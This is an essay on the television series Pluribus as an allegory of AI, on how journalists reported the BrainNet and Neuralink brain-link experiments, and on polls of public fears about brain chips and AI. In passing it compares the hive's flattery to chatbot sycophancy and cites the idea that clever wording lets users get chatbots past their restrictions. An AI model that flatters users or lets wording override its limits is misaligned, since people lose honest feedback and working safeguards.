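*Pluribus*, created by Vince Gilligan for Apple TV, began in November 2025. Astronomers pick up a repeating signal from about 600 light years away and recognise it as a genetic sequence. Laboratory workers build the sequence into a virus and inject it into animals. One of the workers catches it, and the infected spread it by kissing people and licking doughnuts. Soon nearly everyone on Earth shares one consciousness. Millions die during the changeover, including the wife of Carol Sturka, a bad-tempered romantic fantasy novelist who lives in Albuquerque. Carol is one of thirteen people immune to the virus.

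The people around Carol are happy and extremely kind. The Others, as the series calls them, have no war, crime or racism. As Gerlsbeck Premet (2026) notes in *The End of the 'I'*, they say "we" and never "I", and they share every skill, so a former waitress can fly a plane. They can't lie. They also can't deliberately harm any living thing, even a plant, so they are slowly running out of food, and part of what they eat comes from human corpses. When Carol screams at one of them, they all have seizures, and people die.

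Gilligan had practical reasons for making the merged humans so pleasant. In Esquire Singapore's *Vince Gilligan Talks About His Four-Season Plan for Pluribus* (2026), he reckons that if everyone on Earth became telepathic tomorrow, the world would end within half an hour, so the virus had to bring some contentment along with the "psychic glue". The plot also required it, because seven billion people who disliked Carol would soon have got rid of her.

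The Others say they have a "biological imperative" to add her to their shared mind. In the sixth of the nine episodes, she learns that they need stem cells from her body and won't take them without her permission, so she seems safe. Begeek's *Pluribus saison 2 démarre son tournage, mais le retour pourrait attendre 2028* (2026) recounts that she then learns they have taken eggs she froze before the infection and can use those to add her against her will. She goes home, teams up with Manousos, an immune man from Paraguay, and receives an atomic bomb.

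| Story | What joins people | Consent | What remains of the individual | Ascent or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Childhood's End* (1953) | Evolution, under alien supervision | None | Nothing a parent could recognise | Ascent for the children, extinction for everyone else |
| The Borg (from 1989) | Force and implants | None | A captive self that others can sometimes rescue | Death |
| *Evangelion* (1995–97) | A committee's secret plan | Shinji decides for everyone | Enough to choose to come back | An end to loneliness, which Shinji refuses |
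| *Lain* (1998) | A network | Lain decides for everyone | Unclear, though a dead girl still sends emails | A loss, which Lain reverses |
| *Pluribus* (from 2025) | Infection | None for billions; thirteen can hold out for a while | Memories and skills, but no "I" | Left open |

The consent column matters most for inferring public attitudes from these stories. Nobody in them asks the whole population whether it wants to merge. Somebody imposes the union, or one teenager decides for the species. A viewer who comes away hating the idea of a shared mind may instead hate the coercion, and may have no firm view about people who join voluntarily.

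One character in *Pluribus* tests this. Kusimayu, a young immune woman from Peru, wants to join her family and expects to keep her individuality while gaining everybody else's. She joins them in the last episode of the season. The villagers, who have been singing to her, stop as soon as it is done and start packing up. She walks off with them, smiling, and ignores the young goat she had been cuddling, which runs after her. The scene is one of the most upsetting in the series even though she consented and nobody hurt her, so viewers who find it upsetting must be objecting to more than coercion.

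### The hive as a chatbot

Many viewers thought the Others resembled AI. In the third episode, Carol wants a drink, and Zosia, the woman the Others have assigned to look after her, tells her where the word "vodka" comes from. Carol sarcastically asks for a hand grenade and is given a live one, which explodes and injures Zosia. Another of the Others then apologises, saying, "Sorry if we got that wrong, Carol." Looper's *A Writer For Apple TV's Pluribus Has Already Accepted Defeat* cites both moments as reasons for the AI theory. When Carol complains that her local supermarket is empty, the Others restock it in an hour and eight minutes, according to The Ringer (2025), which treats their readiness to supply almost anything as a running joke.

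The flattery is clearest in the fourth episode, when Carol asks one of them, Larry, what he thinks of her novels. He says he loves them, and when she presses him for details, he loves all the characters and plot turns. Asked how the novels compare with Shakespeare, he calls them "equally wonderful". The New Republic's *In Pluribus, Groupthink Spells the End of Art* explains why this is so maddening: Larry has read the books and isn't lying, but a mind that contains everyone's opinion of them has no taste of its own.

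Ruttenberg (2025), writing on a personal site, compares the way people get round the Others' rules to prompting ChatGPT, where the right wording can get a user past a restriction. The Others will not kill an animal for Koumba, an immune man who greatly enjoys his new life, but they will go along with him if he supplies the meat. TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living* describes the whole series as a deliberate critique of chatbots, down to the "customer-service smile".

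The comparison is good up to a point. The Others don't invent facts, as chatbots sometimes do, and they don't flatter Carol to keep her as a customer. Unlike any chatbot on sale, they also refuse what she most wants, which is for them to stop trying to absorb her. And the Others are made of people. Gerlsbeck Premet's version of the analogy handles this better because she focuses on where the knowledge came from, not on the Others' manners. In her version, individual thoughts and work disappear into one store of data, much as writers' books have gone into training sets.

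### An idea older than ChatGPT

Gilligan has said repeatedly that he did not write the series about AI. He told Esquire Singapore that he came up with the story almost ten years earlier, before ChatGPT, and "was not thinking about it specifically". When ChatGPT came out, he was appalled and probably noticed "some resonance". Earlier, in 2020, as the plot took shape, he worried that audiences would think the series was about Covid and be too sick of the subject to watch. Reporters did later ask him about Covid.

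His colleagues say much the same. Rhea Seehorn, who plays Carol, was surprised when journalists at the first press events took the series for a commentary on AI, according to Esquire Singapore's *So, Was Pluribus About AI?* (2026). Gordon Smith, one of the writers, concedes that some things about AI "resonate with how the Others operate", and doubts that the team will ever shake off the theory. Milici's *Pluribus writer says he has no plans to reveal* quotes a longer extract from the same interview, in which Smith says that supporters of AI may feel attacked or supported by the series, and that fixing one meaning would make it useless.

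The date of the idea is good evidence about the premise but weaker evidence about individual scenes. Apple ordered the series in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and filming began in 2024, when everyone on the set could have talked to a chatbot. Someone could have sharpened the vodka speech with chatbots in mind, or Karolina Wydra could have played Zosia's helpfulness a little differently, without anyone planning an allegory. Gilligan has also encouraged the AI reading he denies. The credits include the line "This show was made by humans", which The A.V. Club's *Vince Gilligan includes "This show was made by humans" disclaimer* reports alongside his remark that AI is an "energy-intensive plagiarism machine". He has said he would be happy if the series turned people off AI.

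Gilligan also uses the terms loosely, and neither he nor The Ringer uses "singularity" as Vinge or Kurzweil did. In the interview behind Gizmodo's *'Pluribus' May Not Be About AI, But Vince Gilligan Hates It Regardless*, he describes a "true singularity" as a machine with a soul, which companies would be keeping as a slave. The Ringer's guide to nine possible meanings of *Pluribus* uses the word for a community in which everyone acts as one.

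AI comes first in that guide, followed by eight other subjects that include optimisation, Covid, romantic fantasy and grief. The New Republic's critic adds veganism, the supply chain, creeping fascism and the redistribution of wealth. People often see in the series what they already think about. The AI editor saw AI, as did the technology writer Siegler, who admitted that he was probably "projecting", and The New Republic's critic thought the series was partly about criticism. The political scientists Dyson and Dudas discussed the episode with the vodka and the grenade as the "Amazonification of everything". In The Hastings Center's *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno suspects that the series is a comment on the Internet and wonders how the hive would reproduce.

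These readings come from a few professional writers, so they don't show how common each one is among viewers. They do show that people can read the same plot in different ways. If the same nine episodes had aired in 2016, nobody could have compared Larry with ChatGPT, and people would presumably have talked more about social media or Amazon. Viewers who see AI in *Pluribus* brought at least part of that worry with them, as did the audiences who saw communists in *Body Snatchers* in 1956. The series may still strengthen the worry or give people an image for it. But if a survey found that its fans were unusually suspicious of AI, the suspicion might well have come before they watched the show.

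### The second season

*"Pluribus" Season 2 Filming Gets Underway* (Franklin, 2026) reports, based on a trade listing, that filming of a second season began in Albuquerque at the end of October 2026. The first season had become Apple TV's most-watched series and won six Emmys, including one for Seehorn and one for Gilligan's writing. Begeek reports that the shoot will last 225 days and end around the middle of June 2027. The first season spent fourteen months in post-production. If the second takes as long, the new episodes would arrive in August 2028, though Apple has not announced a date. Gilligan has said he would like about four seasons.

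Gilligan had finished only two of the new scripts by September 2026, although his team had outlined the whole season, according to Begeek's *Pluribus saison 2 n'est pas finie, Vince Gilligan recadre la rumeur* (2026). By then reviewers had been comparing the Others with ChatGPT for ten months. If Zosia sounds like a chatbot in 2028, it will no longer be possible to explain the resemblance by how old the original idea is.

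## How journalists report brain implants and the singularity

In a 2018 experiment called BrainNet, a team in Seattle linked the brains of three people so that they could play a simplified version of Tetris together. The link carried a single yes or no at a time, but within weeks a science magazine announced that the three had read each other's minds. BrainNet is the closest anyone has come to building a hive mind with human volunteers, and the way it reached the news shows at what stage science fiction enters the reporting.

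### BrainNet, from the laboratory to the headlines

In *BrainNet* (2018), Jiang, Stocco and colleagues divided 15 healthy adults into five groups of three and put the members of each group in separate rooms of the same building. In each group, two Senders could see the whole game, in which a falling block fills a gap only if it is the right way up. The third member, the Receiver, couldn't see the gap but decided whether to turn the block over.

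A Sender looked at a light flashing 17 times a second to answer "yes, turn the block", or one flashing 15 times a second to answer "no". Watching a flickering light produces brain activity at the same frequency, which electrodes in a cap picked up through the scalp. A computer compared brain activity at the two frequencies for ten seconds and passed the answer to a magnetic coil behind the Receiver's head. The coil's pulse was strong enough to make the Receiver see a flash that wasn't there if the answer was yes, and too weak to notice if it was no. The Receiver's screen showed which Sender's answer was arriving. The Receiver then chose whether to turn the block, also by looking at flashing lights, and the Senders got one chance to correct a mistake.

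The groups averaged 13 correct rounds out of 16 (81.25%), compared with the eight expected from guessing. That is a good score, because the computer was programmed to reverse one Sender's answers in ten of the rounds. The Receivers gradually learned to trust the other Sender.

The cap in this experiment detected which light a Sender was attending to. It did not transmit thoughts, and the Sender could have given the same answer by pressing a button. A Sender transmitted one answer every ten seconds, a thousandth of the 100 bits per second that Vinge had hoped for in a link to the brain. Jiang and colleagues list the low rate as a limitation. But they used some of the grand language themselves before any journalist saw the work. Their abstract refers to a "social network" of connected brains, and they suggested that a cloud server could let brains interact "on a global scale".

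The first wave of coverage came after the paper appeared online that autumn. MIT Technology Review's *The first “social network” of brains lets three people transmit thoughts* took part of its headline from the abstract but added the claim about transmitting thoughts. Further down, the article gave the data rate as "just one bit per interaction". In *Brain Network Lets Three People Communicate With Their Thoughts*, Dengler (2018) wrote for Discover that scientists were "making science fiction a reality" and that the three people had read each other's minds. She also reported a forecast by Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, that networks of human brains could solve some of humanity's most important problems, which is essentially the idea of a global brain.

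IFLScience's *Scientists Connected The Brains Of 3 People* (2018) carefully put "thoughts" in quotation marks, but wrongly described one person sending to two, when two had sent to one. A reader of Slashdot's post on the same story, *Scientists Connect the Brains of Three People, Allowing Thought-Sharing* (2018), complained that the headline "oversells the results", since magnetic stimulation is far too coarse to share a thought, while other readers joked about the Borg.

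The second wave of coverage came in July 2019, after a journal published the paper. The University of Washington (2019) opened its press release by suggesting that "telepathic communication might be one step closer to reality". Near the end, Rao called the work "just a baby step" and pointed out that the equipment was bulky and the task was a game. The next day the Independent ran Cuthbertson (2019), *First brain-to-brain interface to communicate using only your mind successfully tested*, although Rao's group had already linked two brains in 2013. MyNorthwest's *UW researchers blaze trail on mind-meld video game technology* took the term "mind-meld" from *Star Trek*, where Vulcans join minds by touching each other's faces. The World Economic Forum illustrated *This device lets you play Tetris with your mind* (2019) with a 2014 photograph of a boy in treatment for internet addiction, who had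 nothing to do with the experiment.

The Next Web's 2019 headline, *Researchers invent multiplayer Tetris game controlled by brainwaves*, was sober and close to what happened, and it still sounds fun.

The 2018 headlines about telepathy appeared some nine months before the university's press release, so the release did not prompt them. The researchers had described a social network of brains, which journalists turned into mind reading, and the university later used much the same idea in its own announcement. The news stories mostly kept the study's numbers but put them further down the page.

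### Neuralink's first patient

The science fiction in news coverage of Neuralink, a brain implant company, comes largely from its co-founder, Elon Musk. At a presentation in July 2019, Musk said the long-term aim was a "symbiosis" with AI that would keep people from being left behind. In January 2024 he announced on his social network, X, that a first patient had received the implant and that the first product would be called Telepathy.

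The device has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot sews into the part of the brain that controls movement. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, the electrodes record the brain activity and software turns it into cursor movements. In a livestream that March, Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed below the shoulders in a diving accident, moved chess pieces on a laptop screen while he chatted. Neuralink later reported that his best rate of cursor control was 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. In May the company disclosed that some threads had pulled back out of his brain in the weeks after the operation.

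Many headlines described a man playing chess with his mind, which is roughly what viewers could see. "Telepathy" is much less accurate, because the signals run only from his brain to a computer, and there is no second mind, human or artificial, at the other end. Arbaugh is a cyborg by almost any definition, but he hasn't merged with anything. In this case Arbaugh himself made the film comparison, saying that moving the cursor was like using the Force from *Star Wars*.

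*Media Representation of the Ethical Issues Pertaining to Brain–Computer Interface (BCI) Technology* (Beck, Liberman and Dubljević, 2024) reports that the livestream had 20 million views by the time the paper was written, so many people got the story directly from the company.

Reporters have also criticised Musk and his company, Neuralink. One article in the collection that Beck and colleagues analysed says that Musk takes inspiration from science fiction but has "missed the part of sci-fi that acts as a warning". More of the criticism concerned Neuralink's animal trials. A campaign group, the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, alleged that the trials had caused unnecessary suffering and deaths among the company's macaques. After 2021, most articles that named Neuralink mentioned the dispute, even when they were about something else. People can share this concern about animal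 welfare without having seen films about cyborgs.

### Is coverage of AI mostly alarmist?

Two stories can't show what coverage is like in general. Researchers and AI companies often complain that journalists mostly frighten people, and *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis (Obozintsev, 2018), opens with headlines that seem to support them, such as CNN's "Robots: Our New Overlords". For her count, Obozintsev searched three newspapers (the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *USA Today*) and three cable news networks for stories between 2007 and 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening lines. The search found nothing from Fox News or MSNBC, so CNN was the only network left. She randomly sampled a tenth of the 632 results.

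Of these 64 stories, 43 used the social progress frame and 21 used the Pandora's box frame. A story could use both. (The thesis gives the first figure as 57%, but 43 out of 64 is 67%.) Twenty of the stories treated AI as a contest in which some company or country was ahead.

The sample is small, and sampling error alone would allow a true share for the Pandora's box frame of anything from about 22% to 45%, though even the top of that range is less than half. The frame was also hard to identify. When a second person coded a fifth of the stories, the two coders agreed so weakly on this frame that much of their agreement may have been chance.

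Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) report a similar balance in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. From 17 March to 2 October 2020, 55% of coverage used the social progress frame and 33% used Pandora's box. The pandemic made those months unusual. CBS News, for example, ran a story about doctors and "hi-tech wizards" attacking the coronavirus with AI, and there would have been fewer such stories in another year. The matching 33% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Brewer supervised Obozintsev's thesis and both counts use the same typology of frames.

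The longest record comes from Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016, extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three online workers to rate each paragraph. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period, but the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level.

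That tripling started from a low level. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, and one worker's vote was enough to count as a mention. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs didn't express it. I would be surprised if such errors explained the whole rise, since I see no obvious reason why workers would misread recent paragraphs more often than old ones.

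Coverage of AI surged after 2009, so the number of frightening articles grew even though hopeful ones still outnumbered them. Someone who remembers seeing far fewer alarming stories in 1995 is probably right, but it doesn't follow that most stories are alarming. Hopeful discussion of merging with AI, such as through robotic limbs for disabled people, also became more common. The link between AI and the newspaper's keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, well before the main rise in worry about control. This timing makes it less likely that film comparisons drove the worry, although articles mentioning AI in fiction did become more frequent over the whole period.

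All of these counts end before ChatGPT's launch, and newer findings are mixed. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* compares coverage before and after the launch and describes a shift from concern to optimism. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares news narratives around the world and identifies a cautionary bias in North America. The complaint about frightening coverage may therefore fit American news better now than it did in 2016, but it may not fit news elsewhere.

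*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, also describes a shift from largely optimistic to more critical reporting. It cites Fast and Horvitz for this, but they concluded that optimism outweighed pessimism throughout. The review is more convincing when it notes growing attention to inequality, surveillance and bias. However, an article about unfair hiring software has little in common with one about machines escaping human control, and counting both as "negative" will make the press look more apocalyptic than it is.

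### Brain implants in the news and on X

Early coverage of brain-computer interfaces was, if anything, too positive. Pham and Gilbert (2019), in *Predicting the future of brain-computer interface technologies*, examined 3,866 English-language articles from 2000 to 2017 and classed 51.6% as positive and another 25.3% as overly positive. About 71% speculated about the future, while 12.7% discussed risks and only 2.7% explicitly discussed ethics. Pham and Gilbert worry that patients who have read such articles expect too much of an implant to give properly informed consent.

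Beck and colleagues studied 182 articles from 2013 to June 2024 and found 92 balanced or neutral, 75 critical and 15 positive. This coverage is much less positive than in the earlier study, but they included only articles that discussed ethics and, as they acknowledge, people seldom bring up ethics unless they have concerns. Such articles made up less than 3% of the coverage in the earlier study, so the two results hardly conflict.

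Articles in that narrower group may have become more critical recently. In the first half of 2024, 19 of 29 (66%) were critical, compared with 37% in the earlier years. Yet Beck and colleagues also write that most articles became neutral or balanced about Neuralink after American regulators approved its human trials in 2023. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and 29 articles are too few to tell which is right.

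The critical articles were mostly about ordinary dangers. Privacy came up in 86 of the 182 and safety in 80. Loss of personhood, the fear closest to *Ghost in the Shell*, came up in 41. But one article imagined hackers making implant users steal or kill without knowing it, which is close to what happens to the garbage collector in that story.

Almanna, Elkaim and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perception of the Brain-Computer Interface Based on a Decade of Data*, used software to classify 65,340 posts on X from 2010 to 2021 by sentiment. They found 59% neutral, 33% positive and 8% negative. Nearly a quarter of the posts date from 2017. The busiest month was March, when Musk's plans for Neuralink became public, followed by April, when Facebook announced its own project.

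These figures are a poor measure of what the public thinks. The search term was "brain-computer interface", which people frightened of brain chips probably don't use. About 92% of the posts contained a link, so many people were presumably passing on news. Accounts that the software classed as broadcasters or scientists wrote more than half of the posts it could classify. Fear made up 14% of the emotion scores, behind anticipation and trust, but the software scores words regardless of context. The most common word in negative posts was "injury", so a post about an implant helping someone with a spinal injury could easily have counted as negative.

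| Study | Material | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | AI in the *New York Times*, 1986–2016 | Two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones | Share raising loss of control more than tripled |
| Obozintsev | 64 AI stories, 2007–2017 | 67% social progress | 33% Pandora's box |
| Brewer and colleagues | AI coverage, March–October 2020 | 55% social progress | 33% Pandora's box |
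| Pham and Gilbert | 3,866 articles on brain-computer interfaces, 2000–2017 | 77% positive or overly positive | 13% discuss risks |
| Beck and colleagues | 182 articles on the ethics of these devices, 2013–2024 | 8% positive | 41% critical |
| Almanna and colleagues | 65,340 posts on X, 2010–2021 | 33% positive | 8% negative |

Alarming or critical stories make up no more than half of any of these samples. The claim that coverage is mostly alarmist was therefore wrong for American reporting on AI up to 2020 and badly wrong for reporting on brain implants up to 2017. Still, roughly a third of AI stories presented the technology as a possible catastrophe, which is a lot for something most readers then knew as a voice assistant.

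### Terminators and other pictures

Journalists refer to films less often than complaints about the practice suggest. Obozintsev found a fictional AI in nine of the 64 news stories she studied (14%), and five of those nine used the Pandora's box frame. The *Terminator* films tended to appear in articles about autonomous weapons, and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in articles about machines that talk or think like people. A 2014 *New York Times* article used HAL to discuss the singularity and the prospect that machines would leave human intelligence "in the dust". By contrast, a cheerful *Washington Post* article about software that recommends films had the headline "Movie Tips from Your Robot Overlords".

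Reporters have practical reasons for using images from films. Software has no appearance, and a photograph of a server room could accompany almost any story about computing. A film gives readers an instant picture of an unfamiliar idea, and a threatening robot probably attracts more clicks than a diagram.

Reporters' sources are often the first to mention a film. In 2016 the *New York Times* wrote about the "Terminator Conundrum", a phrase that General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American military, used for the question of how much independence to give weapons. The American Institute of Physics promoted a review of commercial devices with a press release that became Neuroscience News' *Bleak Cyborg Future From Brain-Computer Interfaces if We’re Not Careful*. BioMed Central's *Ethical questions raised by brain-computer interfaces* (2017), in which researchers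 explain their own paper, cites *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror* as warnings and *RoboCop* as a positive portrayal. *RoboCop* is an odd choice, since it is about a company that rebuilds a dead policeman as its property. Even Fast and Horvitz used Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, to help define loss of control.

People object to the pictures for almost opposite reasons. Better Images of AI, which offers free alternatives to stock photographs, argues that humanoid robots and glowing brains hide the people who build and run AI systems, and distract from the harm these systems already do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, has complained that he can't get journalists to stop illustrating them with the Terminator. He worries that readers will think such weapons are fictional, when manufacturers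 already sell them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, objects to pictures of armed robots because they suggest that the danger is machines turning evil. The institute is more concerned about very capable systems whose goals don't match ours, and such systems wouldn't need a body to do harm.

So the same photograph annoys both people who think the press exaggerates the danger and people who think it trivialises it. The counts can't show which group has the better case. Obozintsev, Pham and Gilbert, and Beck and colleagues all worked from databases of text, and Fast and Horvitz worked from paragraphs. A hopeful article about medical software would count as hopeful in any of their studies, even if a metal skull with red eyes filled the top half of the page.

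## What people say they fear

Films often combine a brain implant, a person who is no longer quite human and a machine that takes over. Pollsters usually ask about these separately, and the answers differ so much that a single figure for "fear of the singularity" would mean little. Most Americans say they would refuse a brain chip if they were healthy, yet most favour giving one to a paralysed person. Most are also concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but few name AI among the issues that matter most to them.

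### Brain chips for healthy people

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* has the most detailed figures on implants. Pew, an American polling organisation, surveyed 10,260 US adults in the first week of November 2021 and asked them to imagine a computer chip in the brain that would let healthy people process information far more quickly and accurately. Of those surveyed, 56% said widespread use would be bad for society, 13% said it would be good, and 31% weren't sure. Most (78%) would not want such a chip themselves, while 20% would.

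Pew also asked about a list of things that might go wrong. About half (52%) thought hackers would get at people's information "a lot" of the time, and 51% expected unwanted changes to the brain that often. Both happen to the garbage collector in *Ghost in the Shell*, but because Pew supplied the list, we can't tell how many respondents would have thought of them unprompted. Six in ten thought people would feel pressure to get a chip, 57% expected a wider gap between rich and poor, and 70% thought it likely that chips would go too far in eliminating natural differences between people. Many also doubted the benefits, and only 24% thought chips would improve people's decisions.

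Views of brain chips vary greatly with religious commitment. When Americans were offered two statements, 63% chose the one calling brain chips "meddling with nature", and 35% chose the one comparing them to other ways people try to better themselves. Among highly religious people, 81% chose "meddling with nature", compared with half of those with low religious commitment. This source of unease has no obvious connection with films about cyborgs. People who had already heard of the idea were no more hostile than average, with 55% calling it bad for society and 19% good. They might be expected to be more hostile if alarming stories had put people off, but this is weak evidence because people who like technology are probably also more likely to have heard of brain chips.

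Control matters to many people. Fifty-nine percent said chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53% said the same of chips that needed no surgery. Both figures could include people who would still oppose the chips, but less strongly.

Pew's surveys don't show clearly whether Americans have become more opposed to brain chips. Two-thirds said in 2016 that they would not want one, and the share was about 12 points higher in 2021, but the question had changed. The 2016 version described a surgically implanted chip that would give a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information". The 2021 version dropped concentration, a benefit that some students and office workers might want. The mention of surgery in 2016 presumably put some people off, which would have made the rise look smaller. Without an experiment comparing the two wordings, there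 is no way to know how much of the 12 points is a change of mind. Opinion barely moved on a question that Pew worded more similarly in both years. In 2016, 74% thought people would start using the implants before anyone fully understood the effects, compared with 78% in 2021.

A poll by YouGov (2024) is even easier to misread. Across 17 countries and territories, 20% of respondents would consider having a chip implanted, which coincidentally matches the percentage of Americans who told Pew that they would want one. In YouGov's American sample, only 11% would consider it and 76% would not. The two polls asked different questions, so the gap between 20% and 11% doesn't show that American interest nearly halved. Pew described a benefit, whereas YouGov, judging by its write-up, simply asked people to imagine a chip that had reached the market. YouGov also counted people who weren't sure, which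 leaves fewer to say yes. On the other hand, considering a chip is a weaker commitment than wanting one, so that difference should have raised YouGov's figure.

Good polls on implants have been scarce since Neuralink operated on its first patient. Pew Research Center responded to that news by revisiting answers from 2021 in *Computer chips in human brains*. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026) reports a newer survey of 500 American consumers from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In it, 39% were interested in brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood, and 29% would use devices controlled by thought. The 39% figure is for sensing that requires no surgery, and an investor has an obvious reason to look for customers, so the survey can't show whether Americans have warmed to implants since 2021.

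### The same chip as a treatment

Opinion reverses when the chip is for someone who is ill. In Pew's 2021 survey, 77% favoured implants that would help paralysed people move, and only 8% opposed them. Implants to treat age-related mental decline had 64% support.

Support fell sharply when the question didn't mention a patient. Americans split almost evenly on chips that translate thoughts into text, with 32% for and 34% against, and they opposed chips for searching the Internet by thought, by 42% to 25%. But translating thoughts into text is a treatment for some people, and surgeons had recently used the technology to help a man with a severe spinal cord injury write. If Pew had described him in the question, the result might well have been closer to the 77%. A newspaper could therefore cite accurate numbers from the same survey to report either that Americans dread brain chips or that they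 welcome them.

When people consider implants as medicine, their worries become more medical. In a British survey, *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces*, most of the worry was about the difficulty and risk of implanting and removing the device.

### "Am I still me?"

Polls are a poor way to find out what people mean by losing their humanity, so the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, paid for a series of long discussions. *From our brain to the world* (van Mil, Hopkins and Kinsella, 2019) describes them. The organisers recruited 73 people in Sheffield, Glasgow and London. About a third were quick to take up new technology and another third resisted it. The participants met for an evening and later for a full day to watch films about brain and nerve devices and question experts. Between the two meetings, they interviewed friends.

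The medical devices delighted participants. "Wow!" was a common reaction to a film in which an implant helped a Paralympian stand up from her wheelchair. Participants at first found the non-medical uses frivolous by comparison, but some later saw advantages, such as help with learning.

Their deeper fears were about the self. One person in Sheffield, discussing implants for psychological conditions, wondered whether a doctor or the government might alter someone's personality, and asked, "Am I still me?" In London, a participant who had watched a film about connecting brains to the Internet worried that people could download information without having to learn or live through anything. "You're just a cyborg, really", the participant said. The Londoner used the word for someone who has skipped the experiences that make a person, whereas Clynes and Kline had wanted their cyborgs to be free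 to explore and think.

One participant in Sheffield said "we're opening up a Pandora's box". But the organisers had shown the groups clips about humans competing with AI and urged them to think big about society up to 2100, so some of the grander worries may have come from the materials. The 73 participants were also too few to show how common a fear is.

A Japanese survey measured the fear of becoming someone else. In the summer of 2022, researchers questioned 2,000 members of the public and 108 neuroscientists about the use of "brain information", which covers recording and influencing brain activity with implants and many other methods. Among the public, 64% approved of promoting its use, 4% disapproved and the rest were undecided. While 79% found medical uses acceptable, 30% found commercial uses unacceptable and another 43% couldn't decide about them.

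More than 80% of the citizens thought that ethical guidelines should address psychological continuity, roughly whether someone remains the same person. It ranked among their top concerns, along with privacy, data management and responsibility for accidents. The researchers conclude that the public took an interest in this philosophical issue while neuroscientists put more emphasis on the science. But the neuroscientists also rated continuity highly, so the contrast seems smaller than that, and experts don't seem to dismiss the public's concern. It is also easy to call an item on a list important, and few people will tell a researcher that privacy or personal identity doesn't matter.

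The neuroscientists and the public differed much more about the media. 73% of the neuroscientists disagreed that people can pick out appropriate information about neuroscience, compared with 28% of the public. Scientists evidently believe that news coverage sways other people, but their belief doesn't show how much it does.

In American surveys from 2026, 64.4% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that AI would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). Almost the same share, 65.9%, agreed that AI would allow humanity to push beyond its current limits. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least 30% must have agreed with both, because the percentages add up to more than 130. People who expect AI to push humanity beyond its limits may not want that to happen.

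*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes a danger to people's relationships and sense of purpose. In its May 2026 poll, 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. Asked to choose between two statements, 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36% agreed that it would help them find greater purpose by freeing them from routine work. A person in this scenario has no implant and remains entirely human, but has little to do and fewer people to talk to. A headline about Americans who fear "losing their humanity" to AI could refer to this scenario or to the Londoner's cyborg.

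### Eight hopes and fears in Britain

*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, covers several of these fears in one survey, so they can be compared. It pairs each of four hopes that recur in English-language stories about intelligent machines with a fear that the hope can turn into. One pair, Immortality and Inhumanity, matches the hope of a much longer life with the fear that a person who relies on machines to stay alive will lose their identity and become more machine than human.

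Cave and colleagues tested the ideas in an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. Respondents who had heard of AI saw all eight ideas in random order, without the labels or the pairing. They marked those they had come across in the media or in conversation, then rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement, and scored likelihood in a similar way.

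| Idea | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Transform medicine so that people could live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
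| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation | Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising | Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

Inhumanity was the idea that the fewest respondents had heard of and the fewest expected to come true, but 38% were concerned about it. Since only 13% remembered coming across it, at least a quarter of respondents were concerned about an idea they didn't recall from any film, article or conversation. The idea seems able to worry people as soon as they hear it, which counts against the view that people fear becoming cyborgs because stories taught them to. Fiction may still have influenced these respondents, since some of them had surely seen *RoboCop*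 or the Borg and failed to make the connection.

The pair is also less balanced than it looks. The sentence about living forever begins with better medicine, which would appeal even to someone with no wish to live forever. The sentence about becoming more machine than human mentions no benefit except an unspecified enhancement. A fairer test might have described one device that both prolonged life and replaced much of the body. Cave and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in another pair. They meant Obsolescence to be mainly about work, but the wording also mentions relationships, so it overlaps with Alienation.

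Before seeing the list, respondents answered an open question about how they would describe AI to a friend. Their answers are the survey's best evidence about the influence of fiction. Of 622 answers, a quarter mentioned robots and 7.7% expressed anxiety, often in a single word such as "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six named Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* got two mentions each. A film can influence people who don't mention it, and robots may have come to mind because they are so common in films, but 14 out of 622 is very few for a supposedly dominant influence.

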